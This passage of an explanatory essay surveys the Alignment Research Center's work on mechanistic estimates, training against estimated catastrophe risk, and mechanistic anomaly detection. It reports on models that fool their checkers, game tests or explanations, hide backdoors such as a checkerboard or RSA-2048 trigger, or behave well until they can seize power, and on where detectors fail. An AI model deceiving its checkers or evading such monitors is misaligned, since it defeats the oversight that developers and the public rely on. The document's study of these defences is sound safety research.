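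By the usual standards of circuit analysis, this is a good result. The neurons have clear functions, one can read those functions off the weights, and the functions fit together into a sensible algorithm. But ARC could not turn this understanding into an adequate estimate of the model's accuracy, for three reasons:

- Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and nobody had worked out what they do.
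- The hand-built model uses leave-one-out maxima throughout, but ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.
- The formulas in the table are only approximate. ARC did not keep track of the errors, which get larger for the more complicated neurons.

The approximation errors matter because the network's accuracy of 95.3 per cent depends on how often they lead to a wrong answer. An algorithm that leaves them out can explain why the network is usually right, but not why it fails on 4.7 per cent of sequences instead of 1 or 10 per cent. Using the hand-built model's 99 per cent accuracy as an estimate for the trained model would give a squared error of about 0.0014, which sampling could match with only about 30 random sequences.

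Sampling also takes very little compute here. One run takes roughly 6,000 arithmetic operations, so 10,000 runs take about 60 million and typically estimate the network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate would have to match that accuracy with the same number of operations.

ARC expects this to require combining the features with the region-by-region method it used on the smaller models, and expects that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the analysis.

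### The open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling's squared error on this model with the same compute. They can test a method on noisy copies of the model. Networks trained from different random seeds provide a better test but take more compute. ARC also provides five other models with the same architecture, and a good method should work on those too. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough, even though it thinks matching sampling is easier than fully understanding the model.

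Nobody appears to have published a solution by December 2026, with or without the help of AI. At least two readers of ARC's post made some progress on the features. One reader found a formula for the inputs to four of the neurons, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in those inputs, but the reader still didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

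The other, Keane, sorted most of the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", and agreed with ARC that neuron 7 compares the latest number with the running maximum. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so the network's mistakes come from interference by the eight smaller numbers. An explanation of how the network handles the two largest numbers leaves out this interference. Keane later showed that the calculation is linear once it is known which neurons are active at each step. Turning this into a mechanistic estimate would require deducing how often each pattern of active neurons occurs from the weights instead of observing it in test runs.

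The challenge seems well suited to AI systems, since anyone can quickly compute a proposed method's error. But the method must also be mechanistic, which is harder to check. A program could learn to predict accuracy from the weights by training on thousands of noisy copies whose accuracy is known. It might score very well, but it would presumably break ARC's rule, because its predictions rely on new copies resembling the ones it was trained on.

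ARC chose random networks for its prize contest because good methods for trained networks were hard to design "even for tiny models".

### Is the standard too strict?

In *returning to arc*, Christiano describes a search algorithm that someone expects to succeed 1 per cent of the time but that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Outside machine learning, people have almost always explained such surprises well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment. ARC applies the same standard to neural networks, and by that standard nobody understands the 432-parameter model.

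ARC also argues that the field has worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC considers fully understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to be close to fully understanding language models. It is weaker against people who have given up that goal, such as Nanda and colleagues, since a very partial understanding may be enough for their purposes.

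Surprise accounting gives little credit for partial progress. In the circuit example, finding the pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although it was an essential step towards the explanation that removed 84 bits. Squared error gives more credit, because a partly correct estimate can still be useful. ARC now focuses on squared error, and says that partial success could have practical benefits in applications such as estimating the probability of rare failures.

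ARC had a clear description of five neurons in the 432-parameter model, down to the individual weights, and was still far from an accuracy estimate. Even a good description of every neuron would not show how the small errors in those descriptions combine. That problem would remain if Cammarata is right that most neurons are easy to interpret even in very large models, although finding features would then be much easier than many researchers feared.

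Partial understanding can still suggest where a network might fail. Subtracting 2 from every number that the 432-parameter model reads leaves the position of the second-largest number unchanged, but about 79 per cent of sequences then contain no positive number. In those sequences, neurons 2 and 4 stay at zero, and the other three neurons in the table hold only the size of the latest number. This gives good reason to expect the accuracy to fall, even without an estimate of the original accuracy. However, the eleven neurons that ARC could not explain may handle negative numbers, so finding out how far the accuracy falls would require running the model.

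## Finding and using explanations of trained networks

People analysed the AlgZoo networks by hand after training had finished. For larger networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an algorithm to build the explanation during training. Winer describes the intended steps in ARC's overview of its research. An algorithm would record structure as it appears in the weights and convert it into advice. An estimator would combine the advice with a description of the inputs to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. All of these steps are still at an early stage.

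### Why training breaks the estimators

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because each neuron's input roughly follows a bell curve and the corrections shrink as their order rises. Neither is guaranteed after training. The Alignment Research Center expects particular high-order corrections to matter much more in a trained network, and an estimator that keeps only the low orders will miss them.

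This can fail badly for a neuron that detects a rare feature. Suppose its input is 10 on the 1 per cent of cases that contain the feature and about −0.1 on the rest, so the mean is 0 and the variance is about 1. The average output of its ReLU is then 0.1, but a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives 0.40, four times the true value. The third-order correction is zero here, and the fourth-order one makes the estimate worse. The fourth cumulant is about 97, so the correction lowers the estimate to −1.19, although a ReLU's output is never negative. If the estimator were given advice that this input takes only two values, and how often it takes each, the calculation would be trivial.

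Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, plus a random part. They take the idea from Terence Tao, who described a similar division in the study of prime numbers. Existing methods would handle the random part, and the advice would describe the structure, for instance by specifying which high-order cumulants to track. ARC wants to update the advice after every gradient step.

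The advice might, for example, record gradient steps. For one training example, a step changes a layer's weights by one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so in a layer 256 neurons wide, 512 numbers describe the change to all 65,536 weights. But after 128 such steps the record would be as long as the list of weights, and real training takes far more steps. The explaining algorithm would have to merge and discard entries as it went, and ARC has not published a rule for doing so.

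### A network with one trained layer

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described its first serious attempt at handling trained weights. The network has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output that passes through a final activation function. The weights into the hidden layer are random, and gradient descent trains only the n₁ weights out of it. For every setting of the trained weights, the estimator has to match sampling on average over the random weights.

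ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because some settings of the trained weights make the high-order cumulants the largest. It works instead with f, the number that enters the final activation function, and expands f in Hermite polynomials of the inputs. With one Gaussian input and two terms, this would be f(x) = ax + b(x² − 1), and the cumulants of f follow from the coefficients:

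variance = a² + 2b²

third cumulant = 6a²b + 8b³.

With many inputs, a becomes a list, b becomes a grid, and later coefficients become larger arrays. ARC labels them with the Hebrew letter shin. Each cumulant is an infinite sum of products of these arrays. The estimator can calculate the average output from the cumulants of f.

The advice supplies the arrays and can hold all the necessary ones as long as the budget is below n₁ runs. ARC believes an algorithm could learn them in parallel with gradient descent. Adding up the infinite sum is harder. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For merely large hidden layers, ARC was looking for ways to recognise negligible products early and skip them.

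This was substantial progress but did not solve the problem. ARC doesn't know whether a finished algorithm would beat sampling in practice, since it would probably be complicated. The setting is also narrow, because in most networks training changes every layer and the hidden layers are not vastly wider than the input.

### Compression as advice

ARC's tentative plan to use a compressed version of the weights as advice is more general. A trained network would be a very unlikely draw from the normal distributions used to set its initial weights, but it might be a typical draw from a more structured distribution. If the advice specified that distribution, an estimator designed for typical draws might work again.

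Winer connects this with *sophistication*, a concept from computer science. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random bits have a complexity of about a million, even though the word "random" covers everything important about them. Sophistication counts only the part of the description that specifies a set of strings among which this one is typical, so it is close to zero for random bits.

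Recovering a network from a short description can take a long time. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing network, learned by playing against itself, with no training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed therefore determine all its weights. A program containing these would be very short, but running it would mean repeating the training. Winer, who calls his thoughts on this subject half-baked, guesses that the right advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

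The compression idea also has a known flaw. Suppose a network first runs its own weights through a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and then uses the result in place of the weights. Someone could try random weights until the first 30 bits of the result were all zero. The result then has an obvious pattern, but the weights look random, and the only shorter description of them is an instruction to repeat a search through about a billion candidates. Useful advice would have to compress the output of the one-way function instead of the weights. ARC has not said how, in general, an algorithm would find the right quantity to compress.

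### Why ARC wants to watch training

Cryptography is also why ARC doesn't want to start from finished weights. ARC worries about *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs, equal in size and behaviour, the scrambled version came from. A neural network scrambled this way would still run, and anyone could sample its outputs, but studying its weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, as the network's structure forms.

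This argument is about the worst case. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would scramble a network's structure, and people have recovered plenty of structure from trained networks, including the smaller AlgZoo models. ARC insists on covering the worst case because it wants to train models against its estimates, and that training might favour structure the estimator can't detect.

Watching training has a practical drawback. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He points out that a developer may only be adjusting a base model that it trained years earlier. ARC would then have missed most of the structure forming and might have to ask the developer to restart training from scratch.

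### Facts that no analysis can supply

ARC's ban on generalising from samples applies to the model but not to the world, and Matolcsi thinks the programme is most likely to fail at this boundary. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. Nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president, so an explanation has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But then "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" might also pass as a brute fact, and the explanation would not reveal that a model behaves nicely only to gain power later.

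At the time, ARC hoped that a well-designed score would direct the search for explanations to use its limited resources on the facts that mattered. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. If the score rewarded finding the connection, the search could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never find anything relevant to deception.

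Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, including things it might once have accepted as brute facts, such as the value of a queen in chess. ARC also no longer expects to need a score that divides up the budget, because one explanation has to work for typical questions about the whole network.

An algorithm would learn brute facts only from the data, by trying to predict it with a preference for simple facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so Christiano expects that no sensible learning system would adopt it as a hypothesis about the world.

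This reply is clearer than ARC's earlier position, and easier to refute. Christiano acknowledges that it also makes the task larger, because the explanation must now cover all of a model's learned structure. ARC can't test his answer about real data until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Hilton had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem, because developers train the models that matter on real data.

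Matolcsi also objects that an AI's success depends partly on things outside the model, such as whether the tools it uses to run code or search the web work. Other people's goals matter too. For example, the concise explanation for food on a shop's shelves is that the shop employs competent people whose job is to put it there. Explanations that appeal to competence and goals are unavoidable, but they are dangerous when applied to an AI, because "a competent AI was working to produce a good report" fits a report that looks good equally well whether the AI did the work or faked it.

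Christiano would treat the reliability of a calculator as one more fact to learn from data. He agrees that explaining behaviour by goals is risky if an AI delegates its task to a new AI, and he offers no guarantee that the new AI will be aligned. ARC would give its methods to both human and AI researchers who study AI.

### Doubts about the foundation

All of this assumes that surprising facts have compact explanations. Matolcsi's most difficult example for this assumption is the *Hadamard conjecture*, which states that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of such grids of size 100 is about 10⁻²⁴³⁰, so their existence needs an explanation. Mathematicians have constructions for size 100 and many other sizes, but ARC could not find a simple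 argument that covers them all. According to Matolcsi, this more or less commits ARC to believing that the conjecture is either false, or true for a simple reason that everyone has missed.

Another critic compared ARC's plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to base all of physics on cellular automata, which are simple rules for updating a grid of cells. The critic wrote that independence assumptions are worth studying, but that ARC had not shown that a theory of neural networks should be based on them. The critic wanted more work on real cases, such as finding the independence assumption that suits the random texture of cat fur in an image model.

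Hilton called this probably the best critique he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He granted that ARC had focused too much on the most specific version of its idea, but he still defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, partly because mechanistic interpretability had done little to beat baselines on practical tasks. The critic replied that, by this standard, Darwin would have earned no credit until breeders used his theory to improve crops.

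Since that exchange, ARC has adopted the matching sampling principle and beaten sampling on wide random networks. This partly meets the demand for testable results, but it doesn't yet answer the critic's main point, which is about the structure that real networks learn from real data.

### Training against an estimate

If good estimates were available, developers could use them in training. The Alignment Research Center describes a scheme with a model M, a distribution of inputs D, and a checker C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output. The checker might be a group of AI systems that investigates each output at length, which would make it too slow to run on every input after release. Training adjusts D to make catastrophes more likely while adjusting M to make them less likely.

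Sampling fails to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes because the samples contain none. Suppose a network M misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No tester can write down the input that triggers the failure. An estimator that took the trigger into account could still assign the failure a probability, and training could then reduce that probability.

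Wu and colleagues call gradient descent on such an estimate *mechanistic training*, and they tried it on a small problem. A random "teacher" network had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons. They trained a "student" with hidden layers of only 8 neurons to imitate it, a process called *distillation*. For each output, with T for the teacher's value and S for the student's, the loss was

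E[(T − S)²] = (E[T] − E[S])² + Var(T) + Var(S) − 2 Cov(T, S).

Cumulant propagation with K = 2 provides every term on the right. To get the covariance, Wu and colleagues stacked the two networks into one with 24 neurons per layer, gave both parts the same Gaussian input, and put no connections between them. They ran 256 gradient steps this way. For comparison, they ran 256 steps of ordinary training with 36 random inputs per step, which took about as much computation.

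Mechanistic training worked, but was slightly less efficient than training on sampled losses. One likely reason is that the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stopped being random as it learned. Another is that the mechanistic estimate, though free of noise, can be wrong in the same direction at every step, whereas a sampled loss is noisy but right on average. Over 256 steps, random errors of 0.01 typically add up to 0.16, while a constant error of 0.01 adds up to 2.56.

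Optimising against an estimate also tends to select networks that the estimator gets wrong. If an estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and someone chooses the network with the lowest estimate from 1,000 equally good ones, that estimate will typically be about 0.32 too low. The theorems about cumulant propagation cover the average over random weights, so they don't bound the error for a network chosen this way. Wu and colleagues list learned and adversarially chosen weights as open problems, and expect both to require access to the process that selected the weights.

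A reader of *returning to arc* asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't also learn to game the explanations. Christiano answered that a loss based on behaviour can't distinguish two models that act alike on the training inputs, but a mechanistic loss could penalise the one whose internal workings would cause bad behaviour elsewhere. ARC would still have to check its methods against a model that was trying to get a low loss for its own ends.

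Someone also has to define what counts as bad. Another reader objected that the same action can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, so no fact about a model's internals determines whether the model served someone's intentions. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the choice of what to align a model to. For now ARC works on quantities with exact definitions, and Christiano says his ideas about the harder cases are far from complete.

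### Good results for the wrong reasons

A model smarter than its checker might learn to fool the checker. ARC hopes to address this with **mechanistic anomaly detection**, which flags outputs that look normal but come from a different mechanism than usual. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem using the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

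The proposed method has four steps:

1. Collect many cases in which nobody could have tampered with the cameras.
2. Find an explanation of why the cameras show the diamond in those cases. It should depend on the diamond being in the vault.
3. For each new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture.
4. Raise an alarm if the cameras show the diamond but the explanation doesn't apply.

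Let A(x) be 1 when the checker approves an output for an unusual reason and 0 otherwise. During training, ARC would minimise the average of max(C(M(x)), A(x)), so the model would gain nothing by fooling the checker.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, another of Matolcsi's posts, argues that "unusual reason" is too vague for this purpose. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the training cases, and the AI guarding the vault defeats them with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but the explanation is new, so the detector would probably raise a false alarm. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set it off. His former colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases.

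ARC's partial answer is that tampering is fragile. If an AI only half-completes a plan to guard the diamond, the thief may get away with it, but the camera images will still be consistent. A half-completed plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. One could therefore use the predictor to work out what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions, and look for contradictions between the images. But if a thief is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI is defending them, a half-completed defence also produces contradictory images, so the test would cast suspicion on an honest AI. Matolcsi adds that the test has little to do with the explanations that ARC is trying to build.

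The method may also miss deceptive alignment, because a model that behaves well in training to gain power, and then seizes power when it can, has arguably acted for the same reason throughout.

ARC often considers a simpler version of the problem, with a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one that gives the same answers in training. An anomaly is a case where the two would disagree, and the task is to detect it without running the slow model. This defines the problem clearly but doesn't provide a way to solve it. In chess, for example, the slow model could be an exhaustive search through all possible continuations, and the fast one a neural network. Matolcsi can't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

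### Detectors that already exist

Some detectors with the same aim don't require an explanation of the network. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal features. Some separated normal from anomalous cases very well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that this may be because current tools show which features are active, whereas a mechanism consists of the weights that connect them.

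Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, work with the weights more directly. Their detector needs a small set of trusted examples:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by randomly perturbing its weights.
2. Record each copy's loss on every trusted example.
3. Record each copy's loss on the new input, using the original network's own answer as the label, since the correct one is unknown.
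4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on the trusted examples. A weak correlation suggests an anomaly.

If the network recognises an aeroplane by its wings, a perturbation that damages wing detection raises the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes together. Suppose an attacker has also planted a rule, known as a *backdoor*, that makes the network call any picture with a small checkerboard in the corner an aeroplane. The loss on such a picture depends on other features of the weights, so different perturbations raise it. Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden mechanisms must generally behave like this, because a backdoor that relied on the same directions in weight space as normal behaviour would damage normal accuracy and people would notice.

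The detector was tested on image models with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. It averaged 0.93 on a scale that rewards blocking attacks without losing accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. On language models, it ranked a backdoored input above a normal one at least 98 per cent of the time for each type of backdoor, even when the models' activations had been disguised to defeat other detectors.

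These results are strong, but they don't establish that the method would catch a scheming model. Researchers plant backdoors deliberately as stand-ins for scheming, and a mechanism that arises in training may share more of its weights with normal behaviour. Detecting rare anomalies also requires a very low false alarm rate. If one input in a million is anomalous, a detector that catches 90 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal inputs will raise about 11,000 false alarms for each anomaly it catches. The method also isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it infers how the network works from its behaviour on a set of examples.

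ARC's own version can't be tested yet. Winer writes that nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it studies why models achieve a low loss. An independent research plan, *MAD Agenda*, does propose concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

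Christiano hopes to get much of the benefit from ordinary estimates. One could use an estimator to calculate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. This method would fail if the takeover left no evidence for an investigation to find.

### The odds

In August 2026 Christiano put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to make estimates as good as it is aiming for, including answers that sampling can't provide. It would have to do this before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete.

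The main uncertainty is whether a behaviour can be explained with not much more difficulty than finding it by training. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not. He sees ARC's work as a backup for the 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Including smaller benefits, he expects the next few years of work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of per cent, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

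Matolcsi put the chance that the full agenda works at roughly zero, and recalled that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 per cent. He admitted that his figure might sound overconfident, but wrote that so much was at stake that he would have stayed if he had thought the chance was any higher.

Christiano says ARC is now making a specific bet that evidence can refute. If the bet is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months of his forecast, between February and August 2027.
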